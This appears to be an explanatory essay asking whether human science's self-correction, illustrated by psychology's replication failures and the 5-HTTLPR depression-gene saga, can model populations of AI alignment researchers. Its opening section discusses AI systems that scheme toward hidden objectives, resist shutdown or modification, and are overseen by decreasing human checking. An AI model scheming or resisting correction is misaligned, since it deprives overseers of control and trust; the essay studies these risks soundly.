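# Self-correction in human scientific communities as a model for fallible AI researchers

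## The argument from human science to AI researchers

Self-correction is the process by which a research community finds its errors and stops relying on them. Philosophers and sociologists have argued for more than a century about how well human science does this. The question now has practical importance because some researchers plan to hand much of AI safety work to AI systems that they trust only approximately. They hope these systems will catch and fix their own mistakes, as communities of imperfect scientists do at their best.

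Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Its everyday tasks include writing code, running experiments, designing tests of a model's behaviour and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. AI agents, programs in which a language model takes many steps by itself, have begun to do some of this work. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes using language models to research how people could supervise models smarter than themselves.

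*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, sketches where this could lead. In this scenario, many instances (running copies) of one model, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research in each round.

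The case for working this way rests largely on speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that learning to build a superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike. This is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could do the second without AI help, they could also do the first and then have the MVP's help with the rest.

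Nobody knows how to build an AI researcher without faults. A plan of this kind therefore needs a reason to expect small faults to shrink from one generation to the next. One proposed reason is the disposition of the individual system.

### Corrigibility and its basin of attraction

A corrigible AI system lets its overseers change it or shut it down, keeps them informed, and helps them find and correct its mistakes. Approximate corrigibility is an imperfect version of this disposition, and the most that anyone expects of early systems.

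The disposition does not arise automatically, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes that could keep it from achieving that goal, such as being shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines corrigibility and proposes a method for removing this incentive. Whether or not the system accepts an update, it receives the reward it predicted it would earn if it could block the update without penalty, so it gains nothing by blocking. The method also extends to new agents that a corrigible agent creates. The evidence so far comes from small grid worlds and from language models that received the goal in a prompt.

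Some years earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a much larger claim. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time. He reasoned that an ordinary agent prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist through its successors or grow. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those only roughly, but it can still predict that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so each generation has a reason to correct the errors it inherited.

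Christiano describes the result as a basin of attraction, a term from the study of dynamical systems for the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Developers would only need to start somewhere in the basin. He also compares successive AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, instead of along a balance beam.

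Much depends on how easily an imperfect system can predict what its overseer would object to. Christiano thinks this is easy. He argues that a machine doesn't need an accurate model of a person to know that the person wants the off switch to work, and that judging whether someone is being misled is simpler than devising the deception. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom he credits with introducing the concept of corrigibility, disagrees. In Yudkowsky's view, such judgements seem easy only to humans, and a system that looked corrigible below human level might behave in unforeseen ways once it reconsidered the principle with more intelligence. Christiano called his own argument "not at all formal" and granted that learned corrigibility doesn't give adequate protection when the learning itself fails on unfamiliar cases.

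Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects repeated repair to fix the faults that testing can reveal and then stall before fixing the important ones. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises a different worry, about the overseer. People can be wrong about what they value, and powerful people often prefer advisers who reinforce their existing beliefs. Such an overseer and a faithful AI together form one agent with distorted values, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect the pair to move toward better ones. A research community has the same problem when its members correct their work against a shared standard that is mistaken.

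### The Basin of Good Deference

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the idea beyond corrigibility. By deference he means having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. A system could accept every correction and still do this work badly because of poor judgement, so Greenblatt asks for alignment, wisdom and competence together. AI systems are in the "Basin of Good Deference" if they have enough of all three to ensure that their successors have more, without causing a catastrophe on the way.

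He writes that it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to enter and "whether this is real". He is still fairly confident that something like it exists, and thinks the more plausible worry is that developers will find it very hard to reach. If there is no basin, people could defer to AI systems only on tasks other than improving deference, and would have to plan for some other end state.

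Keeping AI systems in Greenblatt's basin also takes work, whereas a marble stays in a bowl on its own. He calls this work a tax, and defines it as the research effort needed to keep AI systems of a given capability in the basin, divided by the effort needed to reach that capability. The tax could be negligible, or the safety work could take ten times as much effort as the capability work. Rival projects and other dangers limit the time available for it. Given a good start, Greenblatt guesses, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps one month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The guess assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, which he treats as a separate problem and a large part of the total difficulty.

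Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable target is a situation as acceptable as one in which a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers" did the work, and he invites the reader to picture a diverse group of emulated human minds. Human safety researchers disagree enormously with one another, but he thinks that thoughtful people on different sides would all probably do well enough, though poor judgement might make the work several times slower. He expects evidence to settle many of the disputes, and he guesses that AI systems whose training had made them well calibrated and open-minded would converge more than people do. He also foresees a problem that a small group of humans would not face. Thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI instances might work for months at fifty times human speed, and they could form echo chambers that keep them from changing their minds.

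### The analogy, premise by premise

Greenblatt's comparison relies on a belief about science that many people hold, and the full argument has five steps:

1. Individual scientists are biased and often wrong.
2. Communities of such scientists nevertheless converge on the truth.
3. Certain features of those communities explain why they do.
4. Populations of AI researchers would share those features.
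5. Populations of AI researchers would therefore converge on the truth as well.

A community converges when its beliefs move toward one answer, whether true or false. Premise 2 therefore claims both that the community will come to agree and that the answer it agrees on will be true. The features in premise 3 usually include members who make different mistakes, can check one another's claims and gain something by exposing errors. Another candidate is transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for the community to test the alternatives and then ends.

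Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this for human science. They write that whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or pursued unproductive ones, but that science has generally progressed because researchers built on hypotheses, found flaws in them and revised them. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. They add that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology.

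Carlsmith draws a similar line within alignment research. Some of it resembles what he calls normal science, in which researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or makes new predictions that an experiment can check. Humanity has a good record of evaluating such work, so he is optimistic about automating it. Other alignment questions resemble philosophy or futurism, where researchers have little to go on except thinking and have a much weaker record of consensus and clear progress. He hopes that automated experimental work could improve the methods for judging answers to these questions. But his optimism concerns research that people evaluate. The full analogy requires AI researchers to catch one another's errors after people have stopped checking most of the work, so a good human record of evaluation only partly supports the analogy.

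Few people would dispute premise 1. Six histories test premise 2: psychology's failed replications, the search for genes for depression, hormone therapy and the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease (taken together), the cause of stomach ulcers, the tobacco industry's campaign over smoking, and a series of fabricated bone trials. They also test premise 3, because each tests a different feature. The depression studies had small samples, the hormone and amyloid questions needed expensive trials, and the ulcer researchers agreed early. Tobacco companies profited from doubt, and the bone trials bear on what happens to a false finding after it is exposed. Peer review in machine learning tests the same two premises in the field closest to alignment. Evidence on premise 4 comes from groups of AI agents that already do research, and from estimates of how many independent researchers a thousand copies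 of one model are equivalent to. The conclusion also requires errors to surface in time, which depends on the particular problems that alignment researchers study.

### Three things that "science corrects itself" can mean

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the claim its most ambitious form. He knew measurement at first hand because he worked for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey for thirty-two years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Sanders Peirce*. Peirce argued that induction, by which he meant the experimental testing of theories, is justified because it corrects itself. The conclusion at any stage may be wrong, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error".

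Sampling is the clearest example of the idea. Suppose a fraction *p* of the balls in an urn are white. As someone draws more balls at random, with replacement, the white share of the draws converges to *p*, and its typical distance from *p* shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux* (2019) connects Peirce's remarks on such ratios with the strong law of large numbers, which the mathematician Émile Borel proved in 1909. The guarantee does not specify when the estimate will be good enough for a particular purpose, and it depends on fair draws. If the white balls are larger and so are drawn more often, the share still converges, but to the wrong number.

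Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, objected that Peirce had defended the thesis only by narrowing it. Earlier writers had meant that science would refute its false theories and replace them with truer ones. Peirce's argument holds for estimating a ratio, but drawing repeatedly from an urn will not produce a new theory. Laudan also distinguished a weaker thesis, on which scientists need only be able to tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth than the refuted theory, but repeated draws from an urn cannot provide that ability either.

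In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, first published in 2005, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2017) defends Peirce by emphasising tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the procedure would very probably have revealed an error had the hypothesis been false. On this reading, science corrects itself because severe tests expose agreement that arose by chance. She contrasts this with what Peirce regarded as the weakest form of induction, provisionally adopting a claim because nothing has yet refuted it. That may also correct itself, she remarks, "but with a bang!" A safety assessment based only on the absence of observed misbehaviour would be this weak kind of inference, unless its tests could have provoked the misbehaviour.

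Robert Merton, an American sociologist, attributed science's power to correct itself to its institutions. In a 1942 essay he named organised scepticism as one of the norms of science: scientists withhold judgement until the evidence is in, and they examine every claim by the same standards of logic and observation, whoever makes it. Rivals, referees and journals supply this scrutiny, so it does not depend on each scientist being open-minded. Merton's claim is more modest than Peirce's, since institutions can detect many errors without bringing a field to the truth. It can also be checked by counting the errors they catch and miss. John Ioannidis, a physician who studies research methods, doubts that institutions catch errors reliably, and Bowkis and colleagues cite him for the point that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise.

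People who rely on research also need beliefs to change soon enough to matter. Neither Peirce's long run nor Merton's scrutiny ensures this. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published their experiment on the aether in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity followed in 1905. That eighteen-year delay was tolerable in physics, but a patient taking a harmful drug cannot wait that long. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The plans for AI researchers need self-correction that happens soon enough to prevent such harm.

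### Replication, decisive tests and correlated error

One of Peirce's experiments shows what correcting an error involves in practice. Psychologists of his time held that people could not tell which of two objects was heavier if the difference in weight was below a certain threshold. Below the threshold, they would be guessing and would be right half the time. Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found that the proportion of right answers differed from one half however close the two weights were, as Mayo recounts, drawing on the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler.

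Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds. In this case, another laboratory would recruit new volunteers and run the comparisons again. A decisive test is a study strong enough that its result should settle the question for all sides. The threshold theory was suited to such a test because it predicted a specific number that supporters and critics could both check.

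A test can be decisive only if it has enough statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. If people are right 52% of the time, a series of fifty comparisons will usually look the same as guessing. By the standard formula, a study needs about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of telling 52% from 50%, at the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. Underpowered studies can accumulate for years without settling the question.

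Correlated error is the tendency of several researchers or models to make the same mistake on the same question. If ten laboratories repeated the experiment with objects from one supplier, whose lighter objects happened to have a rougher surface, volunteers could pick out the lighter ones by touch. All ten results would agree and be misleading, because repetition removes only the errors that differ between studies. Among AI researchers, the shared flaw could be in the researchers themselves. Instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training processes to add correlations beyond those that human scientists already have.

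## How psychology found that many of its results did not replicate

Psychology is the first of the six histories because psychologists measured how often the results in their own journals held up. They repeated a sample of their colleagues' studies, found that most of the repeats failed, and published the failures. Psychologists found the problem themselves, as Merton's account would suggest, but more than fifty years after the first clear warning.

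### Early warnings

Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant, or positive, if its P value, the probability of data at least that extreme when no effect exists, is below 0.05. In 1959 Theodore Sterling examined articles that used significance tests in four journals and found that 97% favoured the hypothesis under test, according to *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*. In a similar count in 2010, the figure for psychology and psychiatry was still more than 92%.

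Those numbers are too good for studies with such low statistical power. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) cites an estimate that psychology studies had an average power of 35%. Even if every hypothesis tested had been true, only about a third of the studies would have given positive results. Many negative results must therefore have gone unpublished (publication bias), or researchers must have adjusted their analyses until something became significant (p-hacking).

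The same reasoning works on a single article. Four experiments with 50% power will all succeed only about 6% of the time, even when the effect is real, so readers of an article with four successes out of four have reason to suspect unreported failures. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* applied a formal test of this kind and found a worrying pattern, though this doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

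Replication would have exposed the problem, but psychologists rarely attempted it. Ioannidis reports a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals back to 1900, which classed about 1% of papers as replications. Only 18% of those repeated the original procedure directly, and fewer than half came from entirely different investigators. Journals did little to encourage replication. According to *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?*, a study of 79 past and present editors in the social and behavioural sciences found that they were reluctant to publish negative results, and 54% of reviewers in a related study preferred papers with new findings. Premise 3 of the analogy usually assumes that researchers gain something by exposing errors, but in psychology they gained very little.

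### The 2015 project

In November 2011 a group of volunteers began repeating published studies under common rules. The Open Science Collaboration reported 100 completed replications by 270 authors in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015).

The rules removed many of the choices that let researchers favour a result. Teams worked from articles that three leading journals published in 2008. The coordinators released these in small batches so that nobody could search all of them for an easy target. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in an article. It chose one key result before collecting data, asked the original authors to criticise the plan, and registered it publicly. The project reported every completed replication, whatever the outcome.

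Ninety-seven of the 100 original studies had claimed a positive result. If those effects had all been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have come out positive, since their average power was 92%. Only 35 of the 97 did (36%). The average effect also halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated (21 of 42), but only a quarter of those in social psychology did (14 of 55). Results with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Those with a P value below 0.001 replicated 63% of the time, while only 2 of the 11 that had barely reached significance, with P above 0.04, did so. The expertise of the original and replicating teams made little difference. A careful reader of the 2008 journals could have guessed from the papers themselves which results were least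 likely to replicate.

One failed replication doesn't prove the original result false, since the new study may have differed in some way that mattered or missed a real effect by chance. The Collaboration wrote that it had not established any of the effects as true or false. Its 36% replication rate describes a sample of the literature and is weak evidence about any one paper.

Some critics think the project overstated the failures. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* (2019) examines several cases in which the original authors found problems with the replication data. Their objections are in the project's online archive, but the replications are still labeled "failed". The complaint seems fair for those studies, but a handful of bad replications cannot account for a shortfall of more than fifty positive results.

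### Later projects and SCORE

Other groups then ran similar projects on different samples of studies. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated laboratory experiments in economics, and later social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. *Pandora's Box* reports that 61% of the 18 economics studies and 62% of the 21 social science studies replicated. The Many Labs projects instead had many laboratories repeat the same few findings, which gives a precise estimate for each finding but covers little of the literature.

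The newest and broadest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About half of the replications failed, although the typical one had more than 99% power to detect an effect of the original size.

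| Project | Findings repeated | Replicated with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 97 positive results in psychology | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 experiments in economics | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% |
| Tyner and colleagues, 2026 | 164 papers in six disciplines | 49% |
| The psychology papers within that sample | 58 papers | 49% |

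The two projects that found replication rates of 36% and 49% in psychology drew on different journals and chose their studies differently, so the rise doesn't show that the field improved. The rates also depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions to their own data and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, which counts the suspect evidence again.

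Other SCORE teams checked published results without collecting new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises their work. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers, they matched the published result precisely in 54% of cases and at least approximately in 74%. Another team gave each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who each chose a reasonable method. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the paper, though 74% led to the same conclusion. Some of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from how researchers analyse the data.

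SCORE also tested whether people or automated systems could predict which claims would replicate. Two methods of combining human judgements were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. Three automated systems weren't consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about current language models. The accuracy of the human predictions suggests that researchers already had much of the information they needed to find the weak results.

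Some researchers also knew about weaknesses in their own work. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), thirteen psychologists explain how they lost confidence in one of their published findings. A survey for the same project found that such doubts were surprisingly common across disciplines, but researchers rarely made them public.

None of these projects can detect an error shared by an original study and its replication. Tyner and colleagues note, for example, that both may use the same faulty measure. A field's replication rate can therefore be higher than the rate at which its explanations are correct.

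### How many positive findings are true

A simple calculation shows why a literature can fill with false results even when nobody cheats. It uses three numbers: the prior (the share of tested hypotheses that are true), the statistical power, and the significance threshold (the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive).

share of positive findings that are true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

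Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 0.35 and a significance threshold of 0.05. The studies detect 35 of the true hypotheses, and 45 of the 900 false ones pass the test by chance. Of the 80 positive findings, 45 are false, or about 56%. Hal Pashler and Christine Harris reached the same figure, which Ioannidis uses in his argument.

Raising the power to 0.8 increases the share of findings that are true to 64%. Raising the prior to 0.5 instead, with the power still at 0.35, increases it to about 88%. A field that tests unlikely hypotheses therefore needs stronger studies than one that tests likely ones. Low power can also sustain a false paradigm for years, as it did in research on depression genes.

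The formula assumes that researchers report whatever their tests show. If p-hacking turns one in five of the negative results into positive ones, the true findings rise from 35 to 48, but the false ones rise from 45 to 216, and only 18% of the positive findings are true. The false findings rise more because most of the hypotheses are false.

In the basic example, if replications had 92% power, about 42% of the 80 positive findings would replicate in the original direction, which is not far from the 36% that the Open Science Collaboration found. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has measured the prior. More of the original effects may have been real than the example assumes, but smaller than reported. The replications would then have had less than 92% power and could have failed at the same rate.

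### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Scientists usually accept a claim after several studies. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) built a model in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* to find out when repeated testing weeds out false positives.

The model follows a single claim, either true or false, that researchers test repeatedly. A test comes out positive with probability α if the claim is false and negative with probability β if it is true, so the power is 1 − β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers start with some degree of belief in the claim and revise it after each publication by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. They don't know that negative results are missing. The community accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it once belief passes an upper threshold,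 and rejects it if belief falls below a lower one.

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each published positive result multiplies the readers' odds by (1 − β)/α, and each published negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). If α is 0.05 and β is 0.4, a positive result multiplies the odds by 12 and a negative result by about 0.42.

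If researchers test a false claim 1,000 times with these error rates, they get about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals published everything, readers would see nineteen negative results for each positive one, and their odds that the claim is true would fall almost to zero. If journals publish only a tenth of the negative results, readers see roughly two for each positive one. A positive result multiplies their odds by 12 and a negative one by 0.42, so every three publications roughly double their odds on the false claim (12 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 2.1).

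With these error rates and demanding thresholds, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Their best evidence of the actual rate comes from 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. Another five negative trials were published in a form that made them look positive. This bias may be stronger in drug trials than in psychology experiments, because companies pay for many drug trials, but the rate is well below the 20% threshold.

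Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve the problem, because when the average publication pushes belief the wrong way, a longer series pushes it further. In one version of the model, with a false positive rate of 25%, stricter standards raised the chance of accepting a false claim whenever journals published fewer than about 30% of negative results. P-hacking is a separate problem. If researchers report a false positive rate of 5% when the real rate is 25%, some false claims still become accepted as facts even if journals publish every negative result.

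An organisation that runs AI researchers could record every experiment they perform and share all the results among them. That would prevent negative results from going missing, which causes most of the problems in this model. It would do less about p-hacking, since an agent that tries ten analyses and reports only the best one could still mislead the others unless they also check the log of its attempts.

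Nissen and colleagues also describe ways a field can recover. Once most people believe a claim, a negative result becomes surprising, so journals may be more willing to print it. When they added this effect to their model, false claims became accepted much less often. Evolutionary ecology offers a possible example. The first papers on whether animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong associations, and negative findings appeared as the idea became established. A false claim may also conflict with other things the field believes, which forces people to look at it again. Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest claims that rest on one or two dozen studies. They exclude the link between smoking and cancer, which survived scrutiny from wealthy opponents.

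### Ioannidis's argument and the replies

Ioannidis wrote his paper three years before the Open Science Collaboration published its results. He accepted that a wrong result may eventually be found out, but argued that a field's results are not guaranteed to become more reliable over any particular period. A field can gain correct results and still lose credibility if its wrong results increase faster. He also argued that aeroplanes and computers show that scientists get some things right, but not what proportion of published findings are wrong.

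He sorted positive findings by whether they were true and whether anyone had tried to replicate them. Using the 10% prior, he estimated that 53% of psychology's positive findings were false findings that no one had tried to replicate. At most 1% were false findings that a replication had corrected, and another 2% were false findings that a replication had wrongly confirmed. He thought wrong confirmations were likely because the people who replicate a finding are often its authors or share their theory. He gave the estimates as illustrations and said the share of untested false findings could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on the assumptions.

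The Open Science Collaboration drew a more hopeful lesson from its own results. It argued that a healthy discipline will have many false starts and that its project "demonstrates science behaving as it should". According to the British Psychological Society, Brian Nosek, the project's corresponding author, told reporters that it showed self-correction at work because volunteers had done the replications for "little individual credit". He was right that insiders did the correcting, but his remark also supports Ioannidis's complaint that the field offered no reward for this work. If correction depends on volunteers acting against their career interests, errors will be found only when enough people volunteer.

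A different reply, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020), questions whether a low replication rate is a problem at all. It uses a simulation in which scientists mainly replicate findings that attract interest, as measured by citations. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, and only 1.3% receive more than fifty. Replicating a finding that nobody will use wastes effort, so a field might reasonably publish many shaky results and test the few that matter.

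This strategy works only if the field tests popular findings and stops relying on those that fail. Psychologists did little of this testing before 2011. Citation records give some evidence about what happened after they began.

### Whether detection changed belief

Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations to the studies in three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, according to the summary in *Pandora's Box*, and publishing the replication results did not change the gap. One possible reason is that surprising findings attract attention and are also more likely to be wrong. The Open Science Collaboration found that surprising effects replicated less often.

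Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published failure was associated with a modest average decline in citations, 14% over fourteen years, and that the decline grew with time. The two findings are compatible, because a heavily cited paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than a sound but less interesting one.

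Citations are an imperfect measure of belief. Some authors cite a failed study to criticise it, so the field may have lost more confidence than citation counts suggest. Others may know about the failure and cite the original anyway. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) draws on the social psychologists Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack, who expected believers in an effect to point to the successful replications and sceptics to point to the failures. On this account, psychologists usually abandon a theory because they lose interest in it, and seldom because of negative results.

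The journals' own records change even less. Psychology journals issue about one correction notice for every hundred articles, according to *Correction notices in psychology*. When one team rechecked 35 *Cognition* articles with open data, 24 contained at least one number that the team couldn't reproduce on its own, and 13 still did after the original authors helped. Most such errors probably stay in print with no warning to readers.

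Evidence on whether newer papers are better is mixed. Tyner and colleagues found that replication rates did not change significantly with year of publication between 2009 and 2018. That period ended before many of the reforms could have had much effect, and the Center for Open Science suggests that stricter journal policies since then may have raised the rates. In a separate overview of SCORE, the Center notes that reanalysing a paper's data more often gave the same answer when the paper was newer or its journal required authors to share data. Such papers are easier for others to check, but their findings are not necessarily more likely to be true.

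In 2023, researchers from four laboratories made a stronger claim of improvement. They reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings replicated at a high rate when scientists used large samples, registered their plans in advance and shared their methods. The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after critics pointed out that the researchers had not registered the analysis behind the main claim in advance, although the paper said they had. The retraction concerned how the researchers had tested the claim, so these practices may still raise replication rates.

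## Genes for depression, studied with samples too small

The replication projects in psychology sampled many unrelated findings, while research on the genetics of depression shows what happened to a single one. Researchers tested a claim about one gene in more than eighty studies, and much larger analyses later failed to support it. This history can also be used to test a formal model of how a field can settle on a false theory and stay there.

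### The serotonin transporter gene

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. In the 1990s researchers had no cheap way to read variants across the whole genome, so they studied a few "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant. Their favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from between nerve cells. Many antidepressants block this protein. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA beside the gene, comes in a short and a long version. Cells with the short version seem to make less of the transporter. The variation was common and easy to measure with the equipment of the time.

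Early studies linked 5-HTTLPR to depression, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues proposed that the results varied because the effect of 5-HTTLPR depends on stress. According to the review *Depression research*, they studied 847 New Zealanders and found that people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR were more susceptible to depression after stresses such as divorce or losing a job. If this gene–environment interaction were real, studies that ignored stress would be expected to give mixed results.

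The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Medscape reported that by 2009 some researchers had proposed selling a test for the gene to the public. But Kathleen Merikangas of the US National Institute of Mental Health told HealthDay, for the article *Study Refutes Depression Gene Finding*, that geneticists had been "uniformly skeptical from the beginning", while mental health professionals had been less so.

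### Meta-analyses that disagreed

In 2009, Neil Risch, Merikangas and their colleagues combined the results of 14 studies in a meta-analysis. According to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, they applied the definitions from the 2003 paper and obtained the original records for 10,943 of the 14,250 participants. Stressful events clearly raised the risk of depression, but the gene made no difference, either alone or in combination with stress.

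Karg and colleagues then reviewed 54 studies and concluded in 2011 that the gene did change the effect of stress. Sharpley and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2014 from 81 studies. Their method combined the P values of the individual studies, according to *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of earlier reviews. This tests whether the P values are lower overall than chance would produce. If negative results go unpublished, the published P values will be lower than that even when the gene doesn't change the effect of stress.

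Robert Culverhouse and a large group of collaborators tried to remove that problem. They published their plan, *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues, 2013), before they began the analysis. They invited every group that had published on the question and had suitable data, as well as groups with unpublished data. Each group then ran the same computer script on its own records. The combined odds ratio was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.21. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the gene doesn't change the effect of stress.

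| Meta-analysis | Studies | People | Did the gene change the effect of stress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risch and colleagues, 2009 | 14 | 14,250 | No |
| Karg and colleagues, 2011 | 54 | 40,749 | Yes |
| Sharpley and colleagues, 2014 | 81 | 55,269 | Yes |
| Culverhouse and colleagues, 2018 | 31 data sets | 38,802 | No |
| Bleys and colleagues, 2018 | 51 | 51,449 | Yes, slightly (odds ratio 1.18) |

In *Study Reverses Thinking on Genetic Link to Depression and Stress*, Culverhouse told Neuroscience News that experts had argued for years and finally had an answer from the evidence. The Bleys meta-analysis, published the same year, shows that the answer still depended on which studies researchers pooled and how they pooled them.

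### Why so many small studies gave positive results

Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of gene–environment interactions in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009. The median study had 345 participants, and 65% of the studies reported a positive result.

In a 2018 study of about 480,000 people, the strongest single variant raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. A study would need about 34,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study of 345 people would have only about a 6% chance, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. If one hypothesis in ten is true, only about 12% of the positive results from such small studies would be true, so a positive result would barely raise the probability that a hypothesis is true.

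Small studies also overestimate small effects when they detect them. With 345 people, an estimated odds ratio is statistically significant only if it is at least about 1.35 (or below about 0.74). Any study of that size that got a significant result for a true odds ratio of 1.044 would therefore have reported an effect several times too large, and anyone who used that estimate to plan a replication would have thought a small sample was enough.

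Even a meta-analysis of the direct effect of 5-HTTLPR on depression that pooled 39 studies and nearly 22,000 people had only 66% power to detect the effect it reported, according to Flint and Kendler (2014) in *The Genetics of Major Depression*. They noted that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression and that few groups agreed with one another.

Selective publication accounts for part of the excess of positive results. Duncan and Keller found that 96% of first reports of an interaction were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replications with null results also had larger samples than those with positive results. If the effects were real, larger studies would have detected them more often.

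Even 27% is well above the 5% that chance alone should give. The interaction hypothesis was unusually flexible, because researchers could choose among many kinds of stress, measures of depression and subgroups of people. If the gene does nothing and a researcher runs 32 independent tests on different combinations, the probability that at least one comes out positive is 81%. *Variability in the Effect of 5-HTTLPR on Depression* (2015) studied more than 2,300 Europeans. None of its significant effects would have survived correction for the number of tests, but it still concluded from a second, Bayesian analysis that the gene mattered. *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events* (2016) found a strong interaction, but only for financial difficulties. Both count as studies in favour of an interaction, although they support different claims.

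Researchers had little reason to run fewer, larger studies. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) presents a model in which scientists can publish more by running low-power studies, but this adds more false discoveries to the literature. The number of teams made the problem worse. Ioannidis argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) that a finding is less likely to be true when more teams compete for significant results, because each team adds another chance of a false positive.

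### Cheap genotyping and shared samples

Large samples became affordable when researchers stopped collecting a new one for each question. A genotyping array, a chip that reads hundreds of thousands of variants from one DNA sample, made it cheap to measure each volunteer's whole genome roughly instead of one gene precisely. UK Biobank, a British health research project, recruited 502,682 people between 2006 and 2010 and collected blood samples and health information that many teams could use. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium pooled samples from many groups. Once such data existed, testing another gene took little more than the analysts' time.

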